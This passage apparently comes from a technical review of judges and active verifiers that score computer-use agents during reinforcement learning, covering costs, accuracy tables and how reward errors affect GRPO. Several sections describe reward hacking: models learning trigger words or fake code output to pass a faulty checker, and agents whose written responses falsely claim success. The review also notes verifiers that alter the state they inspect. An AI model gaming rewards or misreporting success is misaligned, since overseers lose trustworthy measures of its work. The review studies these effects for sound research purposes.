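The small statistical model that turns SeekJudge's scores into a verdict must be fitted on labelled attempts. For judging recorded attempts, Wan and colleagues fitted it on the same three benchmarks they used to evaluate SeekJudge. This could have inflated the results, but when they scored each attempt with a version fitted without that attempt, F1 fell by less than a point on two benchmarks and rose on the third. For reinforcement learning, they fitted it on about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's checkers. The default training reward therefore still needs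 some tasks with checkers, although they also tested a version without this fitting step.

| Judge | Wan and colleagues' 278 attempts: precision / recall / F1 | AgentRewardBench: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge on untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 / 96 / 71 | 46 / 90 / 61 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 69 / 81 / 74 | 74 / 79 / 77 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74 / 63 / 68 | not reported |
| SEAgent's judge | not reported | 71 / 72 / 72 |
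| CUAJudge on GPT-5-mini | 79 / 61 / 69 | 75 / 54 / 63 |
| Codex on GPT-5.5 | 87 / 70 / 78 | not reported |

The first two rows use different base models, so training may not explain all the difference. Still, the pattern resembles OS-Shepherd's, with higher precision and lower recall. On the 278 attempts, OS-Shepherd-9B did about as well as CUAJudge running on a prompted GPT-5-mini, and Codex had the highest F1. Wan and colleagues chose these attempts because their larger system's verdicts on them were uncertain, so all these scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary attempts.

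### What the verdicts for one training run cost

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost for a modest run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task:

200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts

They put the cost at about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Their list prices for judging the whole benchmark imply nearer $4,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. The same prices give the cost for two cheaper commercial models:

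| Judge | Cost of 51,200 verdicts | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $4,000–4,300 | 11% | 9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | 12% | 8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | $109 | 20% | 6% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $101 | 20% | 3% | 57.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $68 | 14% | 13% | 60.2% |

OS-Shepherd-9B costs much less per run than the two best judges, and the savings add up over repeated runs. But a developer could get most of the same savings by prompting Gemini 3 Flash, which costs only about $33 more per run.

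The better choice of the two depends on which errors the developer wants to avoid. Gemini 3 Flash has the higher balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. It leads by 88.2% to 86.3% on the full set and by 65.2% to 61.9% on the hard subset. OS-Shepherd-9B has the higher plain accuracy on the hard subset because it catches more failures, and failures make up 70% of that subset.

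If an agent succeeded in 100 of 1,000 attempts, precision would be 41% with OS-Shepherd-9B, 35% with Gemini 3 Flash and 48% with Claude Opus 4.8.

How much the judge's price matters also depends on the price of the attempts. Cao and colleagues' estimate for real phone apps works out to more than $2 per attempt, and even Claude Opus 4.8 would add only about eight cents. On cheap virtual machines, the judge could be a much larger part of the budget.

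### Waiting for the verdict

A slow judge also costs money if the hardware training the agent has to wait for it. OS-Shepherd needs only one call per attempt and writes a short answer, but the call can't start until the attempt ends because its input includes the last five screenshots.

SeekJudge makes many more calls, but Wan and colleagues run its Condense and Ground roles while the virtual machine carries out each action, when the processors that run the agent are idle. Only the questions and the final scoring remain when the attempt ends. The training program sends each screenshot and action, as soon as it is available, to a separate server that puts them in order and schedules the work.

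With this overlap, the average time per interaction round fell from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The gain was largest in Chrome, where the overhead dropped from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds, and smallest in operating system tasks, where it dropped from 10.2 to 6.2 seconds.

Prompted judges can use the same method if part of their work doesn't depend on later steps. WebJudge, for example, could score each screenshot as it arrives. Running a trained model on the developer's own hardware also prevents an outside company from limiting requests, changing the model or withdrawing it during a long project.

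### When the agent changes and the judge does not

The accuracy figures for both kinds of judge come from stored attempts, but an agent's behaviour changes during training. A judge that classified 86% of attempts correctly at the start may do worse once the agent has learned new behaviour, especially if that behaviour resembles success. A small model trained on a limited set of attempts could lose more accuracy than a large general one, though none of these benchmarks tests this directly.

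There is some evidence that trained judges work on unfamiliar tasks. Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, whose tasks were not used to train it. It agreed with the checkers more often than any of the general open models tested. It caught more failures than those models on OSWorld and AndroidWorld but recognised somewhat fewer successes on WebArena. However, the test used recorded attempts by agents that had not been trained with OS-Shepherd as their reward.

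General models can also do worse on new attempts than an earlier test suggests. *Weblica* (2026), which trained web agents with GPT-4o as a prompted judge, found that the judge agreed with people 88% of the time. On the attempts in Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time and passed 31% of the failed ones. With either kind of judge, a developer needs human labels for some of the agent's own attempts, including some from late in training.

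*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* proposes training the judge and the agent in turn. The judge learns from pairs of actions at the same point in a task, one from a trusted demonstration and one that the current agent would take instead. In the export task, the demonstration might select the Documents folder, while the agent would press Export immediately. The judge learns to prefer the demonstrated action, and the agent then trains on the judge's scores. As the agent changes, the alternatives in the judge's training pairs change too.

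The method combines the scores for individual steps by taking the lowest one, or a smoothed version of it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, taking the lowest gives a reward of 0.2, while the average would be 0.7. One serious mistake can give a low reward to an attempt that otherwise looks good. But so can a harmless step that the judge wrongly scores low, and longer attempts give the judge more chances to make that error.

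The comparisons also assume that the demonstrated action is better than the agent's. An agent that uses a keyboard shortcut where the demonstrator used a menu could lose reward for a good step. Because the judge keeps changing, a rising reward may partly reflect the judge giving higher scores for the same work, so the developer needs a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

The paper reports that its judge achieves state-of-the-art precision on AgentRewardBench. It evaluates the 7-billion-parameter agent on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find items on a screen, and on Mind2Web's recorded web tasks. These evaluations do not show whether training the judge and agent together produces an agent that completes more tasks on a live machine.

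## Verifiers that operate the machine before they rule

Training can make a judge better at reading a recording, but it can't supply evidence the recording lacks. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone agent told to take two photos. The screenshots from the camera app don't show whether the phone saved two pictures, but opening the gallery would show this.

An active verifier is a model that, after the agent's attempt, operates or queries the live machine to gather evidence before giving a verdict.

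How often a judge needs to operate the machine depends on the tasks. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 321 desktop attempts and classified what each one takes to verify. The screen is usually enough for 40, while 192 require checking inside a file the agent produced and 89 depend on a setting or other hidden state. The benchmark deliberately emphasizes cases where the screen is not enough. In *CUARewardBench*, by contrast, hidden state explained only one of the 53 errors the researchers examined.

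### One inspection from start to finish

Two systems called VeriCUA appeared in October 2026. Google's *VeriCUA* prompts a general model, while Wang, Lu and colleagues' *VeriCUA* trains a small model to choose what to inspect and when to stop. Google's *VeriCUA* traced most of its apparent false positives to faulty scripts.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user has written speaking notes for a talk and wants them in the notes field of every slide. Some slides already have theirs. After the agent stops, verification goes as follows:

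1. A model called the Judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, the verdict is failure. Otherwise the Judge is uncertain.
3. An uncertain Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, a separate GUI agent whose weights stay fixed. The Probe clicks and scrolls through the live machine for up to 15 steps, updates the status of each check and attaches screenshots as evidence.
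4. The Judge reviews the new evidence, then rules or sends the Probe back once more. An attempt that is still uncertain after two rounds earns the agent no reward.

The wording of a check can determine whether the Probe finishes it. With GPT-5.4 as the Judge, the Probe had to compare every slide with the notes, and it kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained Judge had it look for a slide with no notes. The Probe could stop once it found one, because a single such slide proves that the task failed.

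In another case, the question was whether a presentation program's Presenter Console was off. The trained Judge's check included the setting's location, Tools → Options, and the Probe found it in two steps. When the check didn't include the location, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

### Learning when to look

Wang and colleagues first had the Judge imitate about 1,270 verifications by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, whose verdicts matched OSWorld's scripts. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

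| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose an immediate verdict would be right with probability *p*, and a verdict after inspection with probability *q*. Leaving out unresolved cases, the expected rewards are

ruling now: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

inspecting first: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

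Inspecting gives the Judge a higher expected reward than ruling at once when q > 1.7p − 0.4. Even if inspection always revealed the truth (q = 1), this would hold only for *p* below about 82%. A Judge that is 90% sure therefore does better by ruling at once, although one such verdict in ten will be wrong. The schedule thus gives up some accuracy to reduce the number of inspections. When Wang and colleagues later used the trained Judge to reward an agent, the Judge tried to call the Probe in only 4.3% of cases.

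The reward has to include a penalty for probing because the Judge gets only one attempt at each final state. GRPO can compare eight attempts at a task because they all start from the same clean snapshot, but a verifier starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state, since unsaved edits and open dialogs can differ even when the screenshots look the same. The Probe's own clicks also change the state. The Judge therefore can't verify the same state twice to find out whether it needed the Probe the first time.

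Wang and colleagues instead apply the same kind of comparison across a whole training batch, whose verifications come from different final states.

One reason for the limit is that, as Cui and colleagues note, saving a virtual machine's final state in a snapshot and restoring it later is slow and takes a lot of storage.

### How much the training helped

Wang and colleagues trained their Judge only on OSWorld, then tested it on 414 attempts at OSWorld tasks, 100 at MobileWorld phone tasks and 100 at WebArena-Verified tasks. The table shows how often each verifier agreed with the benchmarks' scripts.

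| Verifier | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| MiniCPM-V (1B), prompted | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| MiniCPM-V (1B), trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

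The prompted judges, from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, all average between 68% and 70%, and adding worked examples to the prompts of the two largest changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than model size. The results by platform only partly support this. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 was eight points ahead of the prompted 4B model and level with the trained one, but it did badly on phones and the web, which lowered its average. The trained Judge's advantage on OSWorld is that it used 57% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with worked examples.

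Training the 4B model added only 1.3 points on WebArena-Verified, a gain too small to mean much with 100 attempts. Agreement on this benchmark was poor for every verifier.

On OSWorld, the trained 4B Judge agreed with the scripts on 74.1% of attempts when the Probe was allowed no inspections. With up to two rounds of inspection, agreement rose to 82.0%, and most of the gain came from the first round. The difference probably overstates the value of the extra evidence, because "uncertain" verdicts count as disagreements, and a Judge forced to guess would have been right on some of those attempts.

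The size of the Probe made no clear difference. Agreement stayed between 82.0% and 82.7% with Probes of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

### Screen actions or direct queries

ProRe inspects only through the screen. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turns the user's instruction into an inspection task. If the instruction is "Take one photo", the task is to find the most recent photo in the gallery. A GUI agent carries out the inspection and summarizes both the inspection and the original attempt as short claims. The general model then checks whether the claims agree.

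For this approach to work, inspecting a task's outcome must be easier than doing the task. On AndroidWorld, the same GUI agent completed 66.7% of the inspection tasks, averaging 6.2 steps, but 53.6% of the original tasks, averaging 14.7.

Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, first receives the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did, but not the agent's plans. If this easily gathered evidence is not enough, it retrieves earlier screenshots. If those are not enough either, it checks the live machine using shell commands, Python code or the mouse and keyboard. On phones, it can use only the screen.

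The Interactive Reward Agent writes a list of conditions from the instruction and the first and last screenshots, then checks each one directly by running commands and reading files and settings. It uses screen actions only as a last resort. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 83% of its tool calls were shell commands and 6% were screen actions.

Direct queries also help when the screen is out of date. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had updated the file from the command line, but the open window hadn't refreshed. A judge that saw only the screenshots marked the attempt as a failure, while the Interactive Reward Agent read the file and marked the attempt as a success.

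The studies disagree on which tools matter more. Removing screen control from VAGEN, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, lowered its agreement with OSWorld's scripts from 83.1% to 79.4%, while removing shell commands and Python lowered it only to 82.0%. Shi, Wu and colleagues found that screen control alone helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but made the smaller Qwen3.6 miss many more successes, perhaps because a model that can't navigate to the evidence concludes that the task wasn't done.

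ProRe had the same problem when the GUI agent received only a generic instruction to look for key states. Compared with passive judging, false positives fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all attempts, but false negatives rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. With specific inspection tasks and claim comparison, both rates were 3.4%.

To address this, Google's VeriCUA marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate inspections contradict it, and it abstains if the evidence is inconclusive. It gave a verdict on 82% of AndroidWorld attempts and 78% of OSWorld attempts. Of those verdicts, 95.1% on AndroidWorld and 88.7% on OSWorld matched the scripts.

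### Why the same verifier scores 65% and 93%

Published accuracies for these systems are hard to compare because each study used its own set of attempts. But four of the studies also ran the passive judge from *DigiRL*, which gives a rough idea of how difficult each set was. All the figures below measure agreement with scripts.

| Verifier | OSWorld, DigiRL's judge | OSWorld, active verifier | AndroidWorld, active verifier |
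|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe, tested by Dai and colleagues | 88.0% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| ProRe, tested by Cui and colleagues | 70.2% | 80.2% | 91.4% |
| VAGEN on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by Cui and colleagues | 70.2% | 83.1% | 93.1% |
| VAGEN on Qwen3-VL-4B, tested by Wang and colleagues | 63.7% | 65.3% | not tested |
| Trained 4B Judge, tested by Wang and colleagues | 63.7% | 82.0% | not tested |
| Interactive Reward Agent on GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | not tested |
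| Google's *VeriCUA*, abstentions counted as failures | not tested | 79.5% | 90.5% |

The Interactive Reward Agent's figures come from its own benchmark, which mixes OSWorld tasks with new ones. ProRe's 92.0% comes from a pilot on 100 tasks that were evidently easier to judge, since DigiRL's judge scored 88.0% on them.

DigiRL's judge is a weak baseline, so the table overstates the benefit of inspection. The best passive judge in Cui and colleagues' test, which received all the actions and the last 15 screenshots, reached 78.1%, only five points below VAGEN.

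VAGEN's paper also reports 92.9% on OSWorld, far above the 65.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. About ten points of the difference come from the labels. Cui and colleagues had two people review the attempts that the scripts had failed. For one agent, both reviewers found that 34 of its 361 attempts had been failed wrongly, so a perfect verifier would have agreed with the scripts on only about 91% of that agent's attempts. The reviewers also checked every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false positives.

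Measured against scripts, the scores are 83.1% and 65.3%, and the choice of model is the most likely reason for most of the gap. VAGEN leaves the verifier to plan its own investigation with several tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 1.8 did this about as well as Claude, scoring 82.0% and 80.9%, but the 4B model apparently could not. The attempts being judged also differed. Nobody has compared the trained 4B Judge with VAGEN running on a strong model using the same attempts, so their nearly equal scores don't show which is better.

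### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

On its own benchmark, the Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 wrongly passed 8 of 169 failures and rejected 34 of 152 successes. It was similarly strict in a comparison with human labels on 100 other attempts, where it passed none of the 71 failures but missed 6 of the 29 successes. Shi, Wu and colleagues published several of its errors, and most come from misjudging what the user wanted:

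- A user wanted Chrome to warn about harmful websites. The verifier opened the security settings, found Standard protection switched on and passed the attempt. The script requires Enhanced protection.
- A user wanted a picture mirrored in the image editor GIMP. The verifier found the flip in the program's undo history and passed the attempt, but the agent had not saved the picture.
- A user wanted the terminal to open in the "Solarized Dark" theme. The verifier found a dark theme with different colours and failed the attempt. The script accepts any dark theme.
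- A user wanted VLC to fill the screen. The verifier saw playback controls in the screenshot and failed the attempt without checking the window's size, which would have shown that VLC was in fullscreen mode.

Only the VLC error came from too little inspection. The GIMP verdict is also a clear mistake, because an unsaved edit is of little use. The other two are debatable. The Chrome user didn't mention a level of protection, and the verifier's reading of "Solarized Dark" is closer to the request than the script's. More access to the machine wouldn't resolve these disagreements, because the verifier had already found the relevant setting in both cases.

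The scoring rule can also introduce errors. The reward is the share of conditions met, and anything above 0.8 counts as a success. With five conditions or fewer, all of them must hold. With six, an attempt that misses one scores 0.83 and passes, even if that condition was essential.

### Making the agent collect the evidence

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the agent that did the task also check the result. The agent still has access to the live machine when it finishes the task, so it can look for proof before it stops. For example, when the agent clicks "Add extension" to install a browser extension, the dialog disappears, but this doesn't confirm that the installation worked. The agent should then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

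The agent submits its evidence as a list of step numbers. For each step, the system retrieves the recorded action and the screen that followed, so the agent can't replace the record with its own account. A language model receives only this evidence and assumes that anything not shown didn't happen. It judges each submission three times, and at least two of the verdicts must be positive. Relevant evidence earns 0.2, even if it shows that the task failed, and completing the task earns another 0.8. A penalty for long submissions discourages the agent from overwhelming the judge with screens.

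On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after supervised training and to 36.2% after reinforcement learning. By the end of training, agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per attempt.

These results don't show how much the evidence collection contributed. *SmartSnap* did not train the same agent with a judge that reads the whole attempt, and a language model also decided the final scores. The experiments used text descriptions of the screen instead of screenshots. An agent that chooses its own evidence can also leave out a later step that undid the work.

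### What inspection costs

An inspection can change the state it is supposed to verify. Wang and colleagues tell the Probe not to save, edit or delete anything, but only in its prompt. In the GIMP case, the Interactive Reward Agent tried to dismiss the open save dialog to see the picture better. In another run, it tried three times to close VLC to check whether a setting would survive a restart. It missed the close button each time, then found the answer in a configuration file.

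Shi, Wu and colleagues run the benchmark's script after each inspection, so that the label matches the state the verifier left. The scripts counted 171 successes in the tests of passive judges, but only 152 to 164 after the Interactive Reward Agent's inspections. Differences between replays may explain some of the drop. But if an inspection spoiled a successful attempt and the verifier then reported failure, this labelling method would count the verdict as correct. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in training by recording the script's result before the Probe starts.

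ProRe tells its general model to discard any claim about the inspecting agent's own actions. When Cui and colleagues want several verdicts from one machine, they restrict VAGEN to actions that leave key evidence unchanged. VAGEN was only slightly less accurate without the restriction, which suggests that VAGEN rarely damages the evidence. They still recommend running such verifiers in a sandbox with limited permissions.

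Inspection also takes time and money. VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps per OSWorld verdict, compared with 28.5 for the attempt being judged, although some of its steps only retrieve old screenshots. The Interactive Reward Agent needed 3.3 steps with GPT-5.5 but averaged about 60,000 tokens per verdict, roughly 20 times as many as a passive judge on the same model. ProRe cost 6.3 cents per phone task, against 1.0 to 1.7 cents for passive judges. At those rates, a training run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $3,200 with ProRe and $500 to $900 with passive judges.

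The machine also can't start the next attempt until the verifier finishes, because it must stay on in the state the agent left it. On a real account, a mistaken click by the verifier could send a message or buy something, and restoring a snapshot wouldn't undo that.

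## What wrong rewards do to training

More accurate verdicts take more time and money, so it matters how much harm wrong verdicts do to training. Most of the research concerns language models that learn mathematics or programming, where a script compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 such studies. Its findings are relevant to GUI agents because many of them also learn through GRPO, although their attempts are much longer.

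### How random errors weaken the reward

Let *p* be the share of an agent's attempts at a task that really succeed, *a* the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate. A success earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b and a failure earns one with probability *a*, so the average reward is

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, which cancels the constant *a*. The remaining signal is proportional to 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, or *J*. *J* is 1 when verdicts are always correct and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. Claude Opus 4.8 had a *J* of about 0.80 on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, and WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o had a *J* of 0.31 on the attempts that Microsoft's experts labelled.

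Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how *J* affects GRPO when errors are random. If *J* is above 0, the agent learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect reward. They estimate that it needs about twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. At 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it becomes less accurate. When they trained a small model to write Python, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative, as predicted.

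GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the two kinds of error matter at different times. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

J / √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + Jp

Here *q* is the share of attempts that earn a reward. The table applies this formula to a perfect judge and to two judges that each have a *J* of 0.7. A bigger gap means training favours successes more clearly.

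| Agent's true success rate | No errors | 30% of failures passed | 30% of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

On the hard task, the false positives remove more than half of the gap and the false negatives less than a fifth, because the agent usually fails and so there are more failures to pass wrongly. On the easy task, it is the other way round, because the agent usually succeeds and there are more successes to reject.

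### A group of eight failures

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and all of them fail. A correct reward gives eight zeros, so GRPO makes no update. A judge with false positive rate *a* produces a mixture of ones and zeros, and therefore a spurious update, with probability

1 − (1 − a)⁸ − a⁸

if its errors are independent. The last term covers the case in which it passes all eight, which also gives no update.

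| False positive rate | A judge with about this rate | Groups of eight failures that cause an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Universal Verifier, Microsoft's labels | 8% |
| 8% | Universal Verifier, Browserbase's labels | 49% |
| 11% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% |
| 45% | WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o | 99% |

If the judge wrongly passes one of the eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. One genuine success and seven failures would produce the same advantages.

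Many training systems discard groups with equal rewards, but this doesn't solve the problem. With a perfect reward, the filter removes every group of eight failures. With an imperfect judge, such a group stays in if the judge wrongly passes one of the attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds once in 50 attempts and the judge has the Universal Verifier's error rates on Browserbase's set, where it passed 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. About three-quarters of the groups that survive the filter would contain no real success.

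If the judge's errors are random, it rewards a different kind of failure each time, so the spurious updates largely cancel out over many groups. They add noise to training but don't push the agent in a consistent direction, which is why Rad and colleagues predict only a delay in learning.

A false negative in a group of eight successes discourages one correct attempt and reinforces the other seven. This usually does less harm, because the reinforced attempts are also correct.

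### What false negatives cost

The advantage gap formula averages over many attempts, and it understates one harm of false negatives in small groups. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has at least one success in 57% of its groups of eight. If a checker recognises only 55.9% of successes, as the scripts did on AgentRewardBench, it recognises at least one success in only 37% of groups. The agent then needs about one and a half times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups. This slows training substantially for GUI agents, since the attempts take up most of the training time.

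False negatives can also lower the final result. In one mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.8, and repairing the checker's false negatives raised the score to 54.5.

A checker that always rejects the same kind of valid work also teaches the agent to avoid that work. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common mathematical formatting mark. The models first stopped using the mark, then learned the arithmetic about as well as models trained with a correct checker. A GUI agent whose checker rejected the padding formula that began with IF could learn to write the plain version instead. The user would lose a useful way of handling blank rows, but the agent would still do the task.

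### Why errors that repeat are worse

False positives that follow a pattern are more dangerous than those that don't. Egashira and colleagues added several of these patterns to an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to produce close answers, and by about step 50 nearly every attempt earned the full reward. The attempts in each group no longer differed in reward, so the models had nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving at a lower level than in normal training.

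When the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it but still did most of the arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models had learned to write imitation code and an invented output instead of the working that led to correct answers.

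The false positive rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that rarely appears at first causes few errors, but GRPO makes it more common each time it earns a reward. The formula for *J* assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed, but here *a* rises as the agent learns.

In the export task, a judge might pass any attempt in which the dialog closes without an error. The agent would then get the same reward whether or not it checked the folder, so training would not reinforce checking. This resembles the plateau in the arithmetic experiments. A collapse would require behaviour that the judge passes but that prevents the agent from doing the task, such as opening a finished document already on the machine instead of writing a new one.

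Not every repeated error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate problems did not change, and wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to write programs that the tests wrongly accepted.

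How much errors harm training also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single attempts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models to write short Python programs while reversing some of the test results. Reversing the results for an entire group 10% of the time lowered the best score by no more than a point, while reversing them for 10% of individual attempts lowered it by almost four, although these comparisons rest on one or two runs each. A whole-group reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 of its size.

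A checker that rejects every attempt at a task wastes computing time but doesn't mislead the agent, unlike one that fails only when a program loads slowly.

Even random errors in rewards may limit how accurate a model becomes, as well as slow its learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small models learning school mathematics. The models trained with wrong rewards remained less accurate even when they made many more attempts per problem. Gupta and Joshi add that many systems penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which can stop a model with noisy rewards from ever catching up.

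### The case for precision

Developers often have to choose between a strict judge and a lenient one. False positives do the most damage on hard tasks, and they can train the agent to repeat the behaviour that was wrongly rewarded. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, false positives also lowered the score slightly more than false negatives did at the same *J*. At a *J* of 0.3, the score was 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

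Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) make this case for GUI agents in *ZeroGUI*, arguing that a positive reward points to a specific behaviour to repeat, while a negative one gives less guidance. Their system trains on tasks written by GPT-4o. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, judges each attempt from all its screenshots but doesn't see the agent's written responses, which may falsely claim success. The model does this four times with some randomness, and the attempt is rewarded only if all four verdicts are positive.

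The paper compares this rule with two alternatives on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. The precision and recall come from a sample of attempts that people labelled.

| What the judge receives | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses, one verdict | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
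| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent's success rate was higher when the judge had higher precision and lower recall. But each difference was only 1.6 points, and Yang and colleagues' success rates on the full OSWorld benchmark had a standard deviation of about one point between runs.

The ablation also can't separate the effect of precision from that of *J*. The published precision and recall imply that unanimous voting removed about 40% of the false positives and 17% of the true positives. If more than a third of the labelled attempts actually succeeded, voting also had the highest *J* of the three, and the result would fit Rad and colleagues' theory without any special role for precision.

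The vote lowered recall only modestly, from 61.7% to 51.1%, which suggests that the judge's repeated verdicts are far from independent. If each run had an independent 61.7% chance of recognising a success, all four would recognise it only 14% of the time. Repeating the same judge therefore catches errors caused by randomness in its output but mostly misses systematic errors, which are more dangerous.

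The full method raised the agent UI-TARS-7B-DPO's score on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%. Part of this training used the benchmark's own test tasks, with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

### The case for recall

A strict judge rejects some successful attempts that the agent needs to learn from, and it rejects more of them as the agent improves. By the formula above, false positives and false negatives do equal harm at a success rate of 50%, and false negatives do more harm at higher rates. Keeping the same strict rule throughout training could therefore slow the agent's learning once it is fairly good at a task.

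*ZeroGUI*'s own results also weaken the claim that negative rewards matter little. Repeatedly training an agent on only the attempts that passed reached 24.5%, while reinforcement learning, which also uses the failures, reached 27.2%. If negative rewards help the agent, then marking a successful attempt as a failure can mislead it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the updates for known error rates. One of their methods replaces the observed reward *r* with

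(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

whose average equals the true reward. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so the correction has to come afterwards. Their other method needs only the false negative rate. It estimates this during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the script rejected. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

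*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labelled sample and applies them to every task. A single pair of rates would work poorly for GUI agents because the rates differ so much between applications and between easy and hard tasks. Such corrections also assume that errors are random once the true outcome is known. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes, and a correction failed even with the exact error rates.

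Gupta and Joshi list as unresolved whether to maximise precision or *J*. They cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to prioritise precision, but the current version of that paper says its experiment can't isolate a general trade-off between precision and recall. The remaining evidence favours strictness on tasks the agent rarely completes, especially if the judge repeatedly passes the same kind of failure. On tasks the agent usually completes, recovering missed successes is probably worth more.

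### Training the same agent on different rewards

Accuracy on recorded attempts gives only a rough idea of how useful a judge will be in training. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with a language model that predicted the results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Training with the real tests gave 0.900, and the untrained model scored 0.487. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

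The most direct evidence for GUI agents comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained the same agents with different rewards and changed nothing else. They used two base models and three parts of OSWorld: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and operating system tasks. They trained a separate agent for each combination for 75 steps, on eight tasks at a time with eight attempts per task. The rewards came from OSWorld's checkers, SeekJudge, CUAJudge or OS-Themis, a judge that combines several model roles.

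The table shows success on separate test tasks, according to OSWorld's checkers. Each figure averages tests at steps 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75.

| Base model and domain | Checkers | SeekJudge | CUAJudge | OS-Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Chrome | 12.8% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Impress | 30.4% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
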